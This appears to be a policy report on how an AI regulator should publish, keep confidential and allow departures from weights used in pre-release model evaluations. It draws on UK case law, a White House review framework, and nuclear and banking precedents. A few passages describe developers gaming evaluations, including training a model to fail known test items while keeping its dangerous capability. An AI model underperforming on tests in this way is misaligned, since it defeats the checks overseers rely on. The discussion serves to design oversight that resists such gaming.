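The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reports that the judges agreed the Home Office could have a policy on whom it would normally detain. British authorities have no general duty to publish every policy. However, the Law Gazette's *Damages* says an authority must publish what people affected by a policy need to know to make informed and meaningful representations before the authority decides.

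If a British regulator could block releases, Model M's developer would need to know that cyber had 40 percent of the weight and a floor of 45. Otherwise it might use its one meeting with officials to argue that its safeguards deserved a 90 instead of an 80, which could not help a model that scored below the cyber floor. It could argue its case without knowing which attacks were in the test.

*Lumba* concerns public authorities with power over people, so it would not oblige a private evaluator to publish its weightings. It would also have little direct effect on advice from the UK's AI Security Institute, which cannot delay a release. But developers would face the same practical problem with any influential assessment whose criteria they could not see.

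### The White House framework

The main dispute over unpublished AI criteria concerns the White House's voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials discussed the framework in early August 2026 with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. The order makes the cyber capability tests classified but does not require the government to publish the rest of the framework.

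Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art". In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part.

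Critics on the left and right argue that the review is not really voluntary. In June, Commerce Department export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models led the company to shut them down for almost three weeks. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses hypothetical examples to warn that officials could secretly favor a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes FDA-style approval for AI but says the informal system may be worse, because companies have no public standard to cite when they dispute a decision.

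The secrecy may also help large companies. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the framework are the big ones, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and went to court (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). One was the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Most of the others were emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

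The government argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also cited the confidentiality of internal government advice and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. It withheld the emails partly because the names of the partners came from companies' confidential customer lists.

Some of the government's claims are plausible, since a precise description of the cyber tests could show hostile governments what American officials can detect, and a list of partners could show hackers whom to target for early access to a powerful model. It is less plausible that all seven pages are too dangerous to publish, including any that explain how long a review lasts or how a company can object. Officials had already discussed the framework with several companies, although those companies may have promised to keep it confidential. Bot Mutiny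 found no court ruling on the government's claims.

The White House is not known to have published the framework by early December 2026. On 3 December it announced deadlines for its separate accord with six AI companies, including one for hiring external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The government has also become more secretive about test results. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center has stopped publishing its research. Without the criteria or results, outsiders cannot estimate how officials weigh one risk against another.

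The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise that would keep the tests classified. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors, with federal agencies still making the final decision. It also wants the government's standards institute, NIST, to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

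### Would developers game published weights?

The main objection to publishing weights is that developers will optimise for them. No study seems to have directly examined how AI developers respond to published weights, but Model M shows what developers could do.

The model scores 57 and needs 60. Its developer could gain three points by raising the score for cyber from 40 to 47.5, loss of control from 60 to 72, biology from 70 to 85, or safeguards from 80 to 100. Cyber needs the smallest increase because it has the highest weight. If a higher cyber score means that the model is less useful to attackers, a developer who optimises for the weights is doing what the regulator wants.

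But improving filters may be easier than making the model worse at hacking. A developer that knew the scoring weights could perfect its safeguards, reach a total of 60 and leave the model just as dangerous in the hands of anyone who stole it. A cyber floor of 45 would prevent this. The developer might then aim for exactly 45 on cyber, which brings the total to 59, and gain the last point by slightly improving its loss-of-control score. Comparing the lower end of the model's score range with the floor would make this harder.

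Published criteria are easier to evade when they measure a stand-in for danger. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) discusses laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can plan their training to stay just below the limit, or improve a model afterwards with techniques that need little computing power, and the result may be as dangerous as a model above the limit. Hiding the limit would make this harder, but developers would not know whether the law applied to them. De Mooy would instead keep the limit as a first screen and add tests of dangerous capabilities.

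Experienced developers could also work out secret weights easily. The four weights add up to 1, so a developer needs to find only three of them. It can calculate them exactly once it has the separate and combined scores for three sufficiently different models, all scored under the same weights. A company submitting its first model can't do this, so secrecy would be least effective against the companies with the most experience of the system, which is another form of Stan's concern.

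Publishing the weights reveals how much cyber counts, but not what the cyber test contains. Similarly, a university can announce that algebra makes up 40 percent of an exam without releasing the questions. If a developer obtained the test items, it could train the model to refuse or fail those tasks while keeping the underlying ability. The cyber score would rise from, say, 40 to 80, but the model would be just as dangerous. This would be a much more serious form of gaming than optimising for the weights, and keeping the weights secret would not prevent it.

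De Mooy points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, so that companies know when the rules apply, but has kept its own assessment methods classified. A regulator could similarly publish some of its material and keep the rest secret.

| Material | Publish? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, weights, floors and release mark | Yes | Developers and evaluators need them to predict or dispute a conclusion |
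| Definitions of each scale | Yes, without test details | A weight means nothing without its scale |
| Types of test and the time spent on them | Usually | Readers can judge how far to trust a score |
| Test questions, network layouts and answer keys | Only after the tests are retired | Developers could train models to fail them |
| Working attack code, hazardous laboratory steps and ways past a live filter | No | They could help someone cause harm |
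| Intelligence behind a weight | No, but publish the weight | It could expose a source |

### When a confidential annex is justified

A regulator can put secret material in an annex that only certain people may read. This is justified when publishing a detail would help an attacker or ruin a test, and developers can still understand and dispute a conclusion without it. Avoiding embarrassment to the regulator or a developer is not a good enough reason.

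The annex can affect what evaluators measure, but should not affect how they weigh the results. Two evaluators with the same scores should be able to reach the same conclusion from the guidance, even if only one has read the annex. If the annex contains another set of weights, the regulator is repeating the Home Office's mistake in *Lumba*, where it applied an unpublished policy that contradicted its published one.

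There could be rare exceptions. Suppose intelligence officers learn that a group is planning to attack water systems with AI, and the regulator wants those attacks to count for half of the cyber score. Announcing the change could alert the group. A secret weight might then be reasonable for a few months, as long as an outside body approved it and the regulator disclosed in the public summary that the annex affected the weighting. The same body could hear objections from any developer whose model failed because of the secret weight.

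Someone other than the annex's author should check it. The research centers that the Federation of American Scientists recommends, which include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. They could judge whether the tests work and whether releasing a detail would be dangerous. But they depend on government contracts and may hesitate to tell an agency that it is keeping too much secret. An inspector general or a legislative committee with security clearance would be better placed to do that.

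Evaluators who will use the annex also need access to it, but some will not have security clearance. The regulator should let those without it rely on the public guidance alone without penalty, and arrange for cleared testers to run the secret tests and share the scores with them.

### A model public summary

In its Freedom of Information case, the White House gave Protect Democracy an index of the records it had withheld. For each one, the index shows a date, a length, a brief description and the legal grounds for withholding it. That is a useful start, but it doesn't explain what the framework asks companies to do. A public summary of an annex to weighting guidance could go further:

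> This confidential annex to the weighting guidance (version 2, 1 March 2027, 11 pages) replaces version 1. It covers tests of a model's ability to attack water and power systems, and the results form part of the cyber score. The agency has withheld 14 test attacks, the layout of the test network and the answer key, because publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train models to fail the tests. The annex does not change any published weight, floor or release mark. Six evaluators have read it. Others may rely on the public guidance, and the agency will not count this against them. The inspector general read the full annex in February 2027, asked the agency to publish two more paragraphs, which it has done, and agreed that the rest should remain secret. The annex expires on 1 March 2028, or earlier if the agency retires the tests, and the agency will then publish whatever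 is no longer dangerous. Developers and evaluators may send objections to the inspector general.

If the agency also reviews models itself, it should publish yearly figures on how many it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it concluded. De Mooy recommends the same figures for the White House review, along with prompt public notice of any restriction and the reason for it. She suggests that officials who fail to report should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that their authority should lapse after repeated failures unless Congress renews it.

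## Departing from the guidance and recording why

An evaluator may disagree with a suggested weight for every model or only for the one it is testing. If it thinks 40 percent is always too much for cyber, it can declare its own weights before it tests anything, for example when it applies to become an IVO. A departure for a single model is harder to trust, because the evaluator usually makes it after it has seen the scores and while a client is waiting for the result.

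The regulator can ask evaluators to give reasons for departing from the guidance, but if evaluators are not free to depart in practice, a court may treat the guidance as a binding rule. The procedure for giving reasons therefore has to be short enough for a busy evaluator to use.

### From scores to a second opinion

An evaluator could work through six steps:

1. Score every criterion, then date and sign the scores before anyone discusses weights.
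2. Combine the scores using the suggested weights.
3. Compare the model with the cases the regulator had in mind, using its published reasons and worked examples.
4. If the model differs in a way that changes how much a criterion matters, choose other weights and write down why. Otherwise, keep the result from step 2.
5. Report both results and both sets of weights.
6. Ask a second person to check the departure.

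Fixing the scores before the weights stops an evaluator from adjusting the scores to get the total it wants. But an evaluator that knows the scores may choose weights that favor its client, as participants in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring studies redefined the job's requirements to suit a favored applicant.

The second person can check this. Before seeing any scores, they read a description of the model, the developer's release plan and the regulator's reasons, and write down the weights they would use. If they choose similar weights, the departure probably doesn't depend on the result it produces. FDA employees need a supervisor's agreement to depart from guidance, but at a small evaluator the supervisor may also negotiate contracts with developers. A colleague from another project, or someone from another evaluator, would be a better choice.

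Reporting results under both the guidance's weights and the evaluator's own takes little extra work, since the evaluator only has to multiply the same scores by different weights. If the people deciding on release reject the departure, they can still use the rest of the assessment.

### Model M with restricted access

Suppose Model M's developer plans to offer it only to 40 companies that it has vetted, and only through its own servers. The regulator had a general release in mind when it wrote the guidance. The evaluator decides that the model's cyber ability matters less when so few people can use it. It also decides that safeguards matter more, because every customer has to go through the developer's filters and account monitoring. It moves 0.10 of the weight from cyber to safeguards:

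(0.20 × 70) + (0.30 × 40) + (0.25 × 60) + (0.25 × 80) = 61

The combined score rises from 57 to 61, above the release mark of 60. Model M scores 40 points higher on safeguards than on cyber, so each 0.01 of weight moved from cyber to safeguards adds 0.4 points, and a shift of 0.075 is enough to reach 60. The evaluator should report that minimum shift, since a reader who thinks restricted access justifies a shift of only 0.05 would get 59 and fail the model.

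The result also depends on which criteria receive the weight. If the evaluator had spread the 0.10 over the other three criteria in proportion to their weights, Model M would have scored about 59.8 and failed. The evaluator therefore needs one reason for lowering the cyber weight and another for giving the full 0.10 to safeguards.

Swapping the two scores is a simple way to test both reasons. If Model M had scored 80 on cyber and 40 on safeguards, it would have got 67 with the suggested weights and 63 after the same shift. An evaluator that really believes restricted access makes safeguards more important should accept the lower score.

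The departure still has a weak point. The regulator wrote in its published reasons that it would lower the cyber weight given good evidence that thieves were unlikely to obtain a model or use it in attacks. Vetting customers does not stop someone from breaking into the developer's servers and copying the model. Unless the evaluator also has evidence that the servers are secure, a colleague could reasonably accept a shift of 0.05 but refuse one of 0.10.

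### Counting one safeguard twice

Suppose the evaluator also raises the cyber score from 40 to 50, because 40 vetted companies are unlikely to attack anyone. Either the higher cyber score or the shift in weights would bring Model M to 61 on its own. Together they bring it to 64, so one safeguard adds 7 points instead of 4.

Smaller changes can do more damage. If the evaluator either raises the cyber score to 45 or moves 0.05 of the weight, the total is 59 and Model M fails. If the evaluator does both, the total is 60.75 and the model passes. A cyber score of 45 would also just clear the cyber floor, so the evaluator would have used the restriction on access three times, to raise the score, move the weight and clear the floor.

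The mistake is easy to spot in this case because evaluators measure cyber capability with the model's protections off, so the score should not depend on who may use the model. In general, a fact belongs in the score if it changes how well a model does on a scale, and in the weights if it changes how much that scale matters. Likewise, if restricted access helped Model M earn its 80 on safeguards, the evaluator cannot also use it as a reason to give safeguards more weight.

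The evaluator could have accounted for the restriction in the safeguards score and left the weights alone, but even a safeguards score of 100 would have brought Model M's overall score to only 60. Changing the weights can move the overall score further than changing the safeguards score can, so the second person should ask why the evaluator chose to change the weights.

### Three working systems for departures

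For more than 40 years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has set optional criteria but required applicants to explain any departure from them. The *Standard Review Plan* (NUREG-0800, 2014), which its staff use to review applications to build and operate plants, does not require applicants to meet its acceptance criteria. But applicants must identify where their designs, analytical techniques and procedures differ from the criteria, and evaluate how each alternative complies with the regulations.

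That duty comes from a binding rule. The NRC's *Guidance for Implementing Standard Review Plan Rule* (1982) states that applications filed after 17 May 1982 would have to include an evaluation against the criteria. A binding duty to record departures from optional weights would work the same way.

Under an early NRC procedure, the applicant gave its reasons for every deviation, and the staff then described the deviations in their own safety report and explained why they were acceptable. Evaluators could also use this procedure. The argument about restricted access comes from Model M's developer, so the developer could put it in writing, and the evaluator could reply with its own reasons. Readers would then know who had asked for the departure.

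The nuclear system may discourage departures more than it needs to. An old office letter, quoted in an NRC history, called the review plan "the most definitive basis available" for the agency's view of acceptable safety. A company that needs the agency's approval for a very expensive plant has a strong reason to follow a document with that reputation.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale (Executive Order 14300). The agency issued a 553-page proposal on 1 July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Under the proposal, as described in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, applicants could propose their own risk-based or performance-based acceptance criteria in place of existing prescriptive requirements. More of the NRC's requirements would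 then work like the review plan, which sets a default and allows a justified alternative. The agency's summary includes changes to the section of the regulations that contains the duty to compare an application with the review plan, but it does not mention removing that duty. In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 29 December 2026 as the date for the final rule.

European financial supervision uses "comply or explain", a duty either to follow guidance or to state publicly why not. Under Article 16 of its founding regulation, the European Banking Authority (EBA) issues guidelines to national supervisors and banks. Within two months of the EBA publishing a guideline in all the EU's official languages, each supervisor must report whether it complies or intends to, and give reasons if it does not. The EBA treats silence as non-compliance, requires supervisors to report later changes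 and publishes their answers. *EBA and ESMA Guidelines and Recommendations*, from Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, explains that a supervisor may also comply only in part.

Supervisors use this freedom. The National Law Review's *Seven EU Member States Opt Out of EBA Guidelines* (2016) reports that authorities in Denmark, Germany, France, Slovakia, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that year that they would not follow all or part of the guidelines on bankers' pay. In the comments column of the EBA's *Confirmation of Compliance with Guidelines*, one authority pointed out that the EBA itself had proposed amending the law on paying staff in share-linked instruments. Public answers like this show a regulator which parts of its guidance people dispute and why.

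Answers from supervisors that comply are less useful. In another EBA table, on the pay of sales staff, Estonia's entry is "Yes" and a notification date, which does not show how the supervisor applies the guidelines to a particular bank.

This system would suit evaluators whose disagreement with a weight applies to every model. They could declare their own weights once, with reasons, and the regulator could publish all the declarations in one table. If an evaluator submitted a report without stating its weights, the regulator could record an unexplained departure, much as the EBA treats an authority that does not reply as non-compliant. But the regulator should not copy the duty in Article 16 to make every effort to comply, because an evaluator might then feel obliged to follow a weight it believed was wrong.

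ACUS's *Agency Guidance Through Policy Statements* (Recommendation 2017-5) addresses what an agency should do when someone proposes an alternative to the approach in its guidance. It draws on interviews with 135 people in agencies, industry and nongovernmental organizations. Officials may understandably refuse, because if they let one company take a different approach, its competitors may complain of unequal treatment, and journalists or legislators may suspect favoritism.

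ACUS recommends that an agency publish its decision and reasons when it accepts an alternative that is likely to apply elsewhere. If an AI regulator accepted restricted access as a reason to move 0.10 of the weight, every developer with a similar plan could make the same argument. When frontline officials refuse an alternative they have the authority to accept, ACUS wants appeals to go to a higher official who is not their direct superior. It also wants agencies to assure staff that accepting an alternative through the proper procedure will not harm their careers.

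These measures take staff time, so ACUS suggests starting with the guidance that affects people most. Weights that could stop a release would be an early priority.

| | NRC | EBA | ACUS recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The applicant | The national supervisor | The agency, when it accepts an alternative |
| When | In each application | Within two months of a new guideline | When the decision could apply to others |
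| Main weakness | Applicants need the agency's approval and may not dare to differ | A supervisor can answer "yes" without giving details | Agencies may lack the staff or ignore the advice |
| Best use in AI | Departures for one model | Disagreement with a weight for all models | The regulator's response to both |

### Departing from a floor

Model M now has a combined score of 61, but its cyber score of 40 is still below the floor of 45, and changing the weights cannot fix that.

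A floor needs its own rule for departures, because an evaluator that could waive the cyber floor when the safeguards were strong would again be trading one criterion against the other. Restricted access can justify changing the weights, but not ignoring the floor.

There are two better reasons to depart from the guidance. One is that the test was faulty. For example, Model M may have broken into the test network through a flaw whose solution was already online, so its score overstates the danger. The other is that the danger the floor guards against cannot arise with this model. The evaluator would have to show this using only evidence about cyber risk. If the score is merely uncertain, more testing is better than a departure. Model M's true cyber score could be anywhere from 32 to 48, and if longer tests put it at 46, the evaluator would not need an exception.

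The regulator also has to decide who may grant an exception to the minimum standard. If the standard is only guidance, the evaluator is free to depart from it, but should report the departure on the first page, not in an annex. If the regulator wants to approve every exception itself, it should put the standard in a binding rule and grant exemptions from it.

The NRC's July proposal would let applicants deviate from the general design criteria, the basic requirements for reactors, without an exemption. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes reducing or eliminating exemptions as a recurring theme of the proposal. There is a good case for this, since a company with a sound new design should not have to ask permission to break a rule written for older reactors. But the NRC would still review the design before licensing it. If a private evaluator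 waived a minimum requirement for an AI model, nobody else might review that decision before release, so the delay of requiring an exemption is easier to justify there.

### The departure record and what to publish

An existing standard for reporting test results is a good model for the record. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes what AI developers should report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The team included staff from METR and SecureBio, and 23 outside experts commented on drafts. The standard has 28 criteria, such as naming the exact model version tested, describing the protections that were active and stating whether the evaluator set its thresholds before or after the test. Readers give a report one point, half a point or zero on each criterion.

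Five of the criteria concern interpretation. A report should:

- connect its overall conclusion to the evidence;
- state what would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether anyone registered this in advance;
- predict how models will perform in the near future;
- state how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment;
- describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

None of McCaslin and colleagues' 28 criteria requires a report to state how much weight each result received. A departure record would supply this information. Under the criteria, only information in the report itself counts, because readers may miss what is elsewhere. For the same reason, evaluators should put the departure record in the assessment, not in a separate file.

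A record for Model M could fit on one page:

| Entry | Model M | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Version and guidance | Model version of 11 January 2027; guidance version 1.0 | Yes |
| Scores, fixed on 1 February 2027 | Biology 70, cyber 40, loss of control 60, safeguards 80 | Yes |
| Suggested weights, in the same order | 0.20, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15; combined score 57 | Yes |
| Weights used | 0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25; combined score 61 | Yes |
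| Smallest shift that reaches 60 | 0.075 from cyber to safeguards | Yes |
| Reason | Only 40 vetted companies will have access, and all of them must go through the developer's filters and monitoring | Yes |
| Who proposed it | The developer, in its release plan, before it knew the scores | Yes |
| Evidence | Customer list, contracts, security review of the servers | Summary only |
| Where the restriction counts | In the weights; neither the cyber score nor the safeguards score includes it | Yes |
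| Floors | Cyber is below 45; no exception requested | Yes |
| Second person | Chose a shift of 0.05 before seeing the scores, because vetting customers does not prevent theft; combined score 59 | Yes, but the name is optional |
| What would end the departure | Wider access, a customer running its own copy, or a theft | Yes |
| Conclusion | Advise against release, because the model is below the cyber floor | Yes |

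The public needs enough information to repeat the calculation and dispute the reason. The evaluator can withhold the names of the 40 companies, since hackers could target them to reach the model. It can also withhold any details of the security review that would help someone steal the model. But readers then have to take the evaluator's word that the list exists and that the developer checked the companies on it.

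McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave sensitive details out of a report if they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. For Model M, the institute could confirm that it had seen 40 names, the vetting records and the security review, and state whether the review supports the evaluator's claims.

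STREAM grades how clearly a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are, so a poor evaluation can still get full marks. Similarly, an evaluator could fill in every line of the departure record above and still have a bad reason for departing, so the public part should include the second person's view.

Evaluators should use the same form for every departure, whatever the reason, because American judges gradually stopped using their official list of departures once they had another way to leave the sentencing guidelines. The form can be short if the departure does not change the result and involves no floor. In that case, the two sets of weights and a sentence of explanation are enough.

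### Departures towards caution and towards release

Model M's evaluator changed the weights in the developer's favor. Another evaluator might learn that hackers had broken into the developer's servers twice in a year and move 0.10 of the weight from safeguards to cyber. Model M would then score 53 instead of 57. The regulator has to decide whether a change that hurts the developer needs as good a reason as one that helps it.

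There is a case for requiring less explanation when an evaluator departs from the guidance to be stricter than when it departs to be more lenient. If a released model is used in a cyberattack on a hospital, the harm may be irreversible, whereas a developer can still release a delayed model a month later. Evaluators also face soft pressure to favor release from the companies that give them access. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adds that lenient guidance can deprive people of the protection a law was meant to give them. These people often can comment only when an agency is writing the guidance, whereas the developer can take part throughout the assessment.

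But unequal standards would shift the average weight. Suppose ten evaluators test similar models, and the suggested weight for cyber is 40 percent. Five have good reasons to use 50 percent, and the other five have equally good reasons to use 30. If the first five depart freely, but three of the others find the paperwork too demanding and stay at 40, the average weight is 43 percent. The regulator would in effect have raised the weight by 3 points without consulting anyone or publishing a reason. It would also have trouble learning from the departures, because it would see more departures towards caution even if evaluators were evenly divided.

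Departures toward caution can also be careless or self-serving. An evaluator may want to avoid blame for a disaster, or may lower a score to look tough after passing several models in a row. A mistaken delay also does harm if the model would have helped defenders.

The better solution is to require equally good reasons whether a departure helps a model pass or makes it fail, but to check the two cases differently. A developer whose model fails because of a departure will read the record closely and object to any mistake. Nobody has the same incentive when a departure helps a model pass, since the people at risk probably do not know about the assessment. The regulator should therefore ask another evaluator, not chosen by the developer, to review any departure that turns a failing combined score into a passing one. A regulator that wants more caution should raise the cyber weight or the release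 mark, after consulting on the change.

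## Checking whether guidance works and revising it

Departure records are the regulator's first evidence of what evaluators do with its weights. If no evaluator files one for a year, evaluators may agree with the guidance, be afraid to depart from it, or be using other weights without telling anyone. The regulator has to find out which, because each explanation calls for a different response.

Guidance on weights can fail in at least four ways:

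| Failure | Usual cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It binds in practice | The regulator controls something evaluators need | Evaluators use the suggested weights although they privately prefer others | Protect reasoned departures in writing, and keep the authors of the guidance away from decisions on designation |
| Evaluators ignore it | Nobody they depend on cares which weights they use | The weights in their reports stay the same after publication | Ask for a result under the suggested weights in every report, or withdraw the guidance |
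| It spreads one error to every evaluator | The regulator chose a wrong weight and most evaluators adopted it | Evaluators agree with one another, but those who depart all move the same way | Collect independent weights and correct the guidance |
| Someone uses it to get a wanted result | An official or a developer cares about the result for one model | Weights vary with the developer's name | Log official contacts, and register every assessment before it starts |

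### Why firms follow guidance they could legally ignore

The most detailed evidence on guidance that binds in practice comes from Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, the interview study behind ACUS's advice to agencies. Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017 about optional guidance in eight areas of American regulation, and most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. About a quarter of the interviewees were career agency officials, almost half worked in industry, and a fifth worked for nongovernmental organisations or unions. Of the 100 people outside the agencies, 58 had once worked in one.

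Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, started with contacts at ACUS and asked the people he interviewed to suggest others. This is a good way to find people who know how guidance works, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and almost half the interviewees were experts on the EPA or the FDA. The study can therefore explain why firms follow guidance, but it can't show what share of them do.

The interviewees described four main reasons. The most powerful is that a firm needs the agency's approval. A former senior FDA official gave two rules for getting a drug approved: "first, find out what FDA wants" and "second, do it and don't argue." The pressure is greater when approval matters more to the firm, the outcome is less certain, a second application costs more, or the agency can delay. Carmakers do what the EPA's emissions office wants because they cannot ship a new model without its certificate.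 Paper mills push back harder because their old permits stay valid while the EPA considers new ones.

Firms also want a good relationship with an agency that inspects them often. No bank can comply with every rule all the time, so banks want examiners to treat their mistakes as honest ones. A former Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something "was only guidance".

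A third reason is that the firm's employees who deal with an agency often see it as their job to keep the agency happy, and many of them are not lawyers. One lawyer who represents drug companies says these employees treat guidance as "the law" even when the company's lawyers explain that it is optional.

Finally, firms follow guidance because they fear enforcement. The inspector general of the US health department bars 3,000 to 4,000 people and firms a year from federal health programmes, and several hospitals closed soon after losing access. A firm facing that penalty will settle even if it has a good legal argument, so it follows the guidance to avoid a dispute.

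Parrillo found that most of the pressure on firms to follow guidance comes from the powers legislators gave the agency, and little from officials trying to evade the rulemaking process. Some interviewees thought firms exaggerated the FDA's willingness to retaliate, but firms acted on the fear anyway. A sincere promise of flexibility may therefore change little. A regulator also cannot wait for a court to point out the problem, because American courts look mainly at the wording of guidance and almost never strike it down solely because of how an agency applies it.

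### Evaluators with something to lose

The closest parallel to a designated AI evaluator is an organic food certifier. The US Department of Agriculture accredits outside organisations for five years at a time to inspect farms and businesses that want to use its organic label, and a certifier cannot operate without this accreditation. The department cannot issue a warning to a certifier just for ignoring guidance, but it can issue one for breaking a rule, even when its interpretation of that rule matches the guidance.

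Certifiers have some protection, because their accreditation continues while the department considers renewing it and they get time to correct any problem it finds. Even so, the programme's head told Parrillo that certifiers complained about some guidance but "reluctantly" followed it. The president of a large certifier explained that contesting a warning means "playing for all the marbles", and that the warning itself brings bad publicity.

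California's IVOs would probably behave the same way. SB 813 sets no fixed term for a designation, so they don't face the pressure of regular renewals, but the agency can still suspend them. The agency could copy the certifiers' protections by letting an IVO keep working while it contests a suspension, except in cases of fraud or serious security lapses. This would probably reduce the pressure but not remove it.

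Evaluators that depend on developers' fees need to stay on good terms with both their clients and the regulator. One of Parrillo's interviewees thought a bank might defy guidance over a business line worth \$100 million, but not over one worth \$10 million or \$20 million. Similarly, an evaluator might depart from the guidance for its largest client, at the risk of annoying the regulator, and follow it for everyone else. Its average departure rate would look unremarkable, so the regulator should compare the departures for each client with the share of the evaluator's income that client provides.

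SB 813 would give the state only part of this information. According to the text on GovBuddy, IVOs would have to report changes to their funding sources that could affect their independence, but not how much each developer pays them. The bill would ban payments that depend on the result, but a developer could still reward a favorable conclusion with another contract the next year.

The possibility of a lawsuit also adds pressure to follow guidance. Under SB 813, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant in court, although failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability. Parrillo describes lawsuits in which consumers used FDA warning letters against food companies. The FDA had based those letters on the companies' failure to follow guidance. A former FDA official said that large companies could handle these suits but small ones suffered.

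An evaluator's lawyers would see the same danger. If the evaluator gave cyber risk less weight than the guidance suggested, passed the model, and the model then helped someone attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would immediately cite the departure. A departure towards caution carries much less legal risk because it is hard to sue over an attack that never happened. Evaluators might therefore depart only towards caution, whatever the evidence. The guidance could state that a reasoned departure is not a sign of carelessness, but courts would not have to agree.

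### When evaluators ignore the guidance

The same study suggests where evaluators are likely to ignore guidance. Parrillo identifies four areas in which firms feel less pressure to follow it, including consumer protection and, except at large firms, workplace safety. Firms in these areas generally don't need the agency's approval, rarely deal with it and employ few compliance staff.

Inspections alone don't explain the difference. The US workplace safety agency is often said to have enough inspectors to visit each employer about once in 70 years. A lawyer for pesticide makers said that the EPA's pesticide office has even less capacity for enforcement, but the makers stay close to it because they need its approval for new products. An EPA official said that once makers have that approval, they can answer further requests with "thanks, we're not interested".

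Private evaluators may well ignore the advice of the UK's AI Security Institute, since they need nothing from it. If they reported results under both the institute's weights and their own, developers, insurers and journalists could ask about the difference. If evaluators won't do even that, the institute should find out whether they consider its weights wrong before it tries to make them comply, because withdrawing bad guidance is better than enforcing it.

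### When everyone makes the same mistake

Guidance that spreads an error can look successful because adoption is high and developers complain less about inconsistency. The few evaluators that still use other weights may be the most useful for finding the error, so a regulator should read their reasons before trying to persuade them to change. It can also repeat the swing-weighting exercise once a year with people who had no part in the guidance and have not read it, such as security staff at banks or hospitals. If the guidance gives cyber a weight of 30 percent and three new panels all put it near 50, the regulator has good reason to reconsider that weight.

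### Pressure from officials

An official who wants a particular result may be able to get it by phoning the evaluator, without changing the guidance. The leading recent American case on this kind of pressure is *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024.

In 2018 Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, sent guidance letters about the NRA, a gun rights group, to the insurers and banks her department regulated. The letters, which the law firm Rieders Travis quotes, only "encouraged" firms to review their relationships with such groups and manage the "reputational risks". She and the governor issued a joint press release the same day, and she had already met privately with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. The NRA claimed that insurers dropped it because they feared reprisals.

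The court held that an official may argue for her views as forcefully as she likes but may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression", as JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024) reports. The court treated the private meeting as evidence that firms would reasonably have read the letters as a threat. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) finds this reasoning a little confusing, because only Lloyd's and the department would have known about the meeting.

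The decision has limits. The court had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true, as CBS News explains, and an appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices saw themselves as applying an existing distinction between persuading private companies and coercing them.

Suppose a state agency sends IVOs a letter that "encourages" them to consider the reputational risk of passing models from a developer whose chief executive has criticised the governor. The letter is nominally optional, but the agency can suspend anyone who receives it. If the purpose was to punish the executive's criticism, *Vullo* would be a strong precedent against the agency. An evaluator might also rely on it if officials threatened its designation to suppress an unwelcome report. The case would probably be less useful if officials pressed evaluators to lower the cyber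 weight to attract investment, because the officials would not be punishing anyone for speech.

The regulator can make pressure on evaluators easier to detect by logging every conversation its officials have with them about a model under assessment. It should also ban officials from suggesting a conclusion before the report is final. The log should go to someone outside the regulator, such as an inspector general, because the officials who apply the pressure may also control the regulator's files.

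### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

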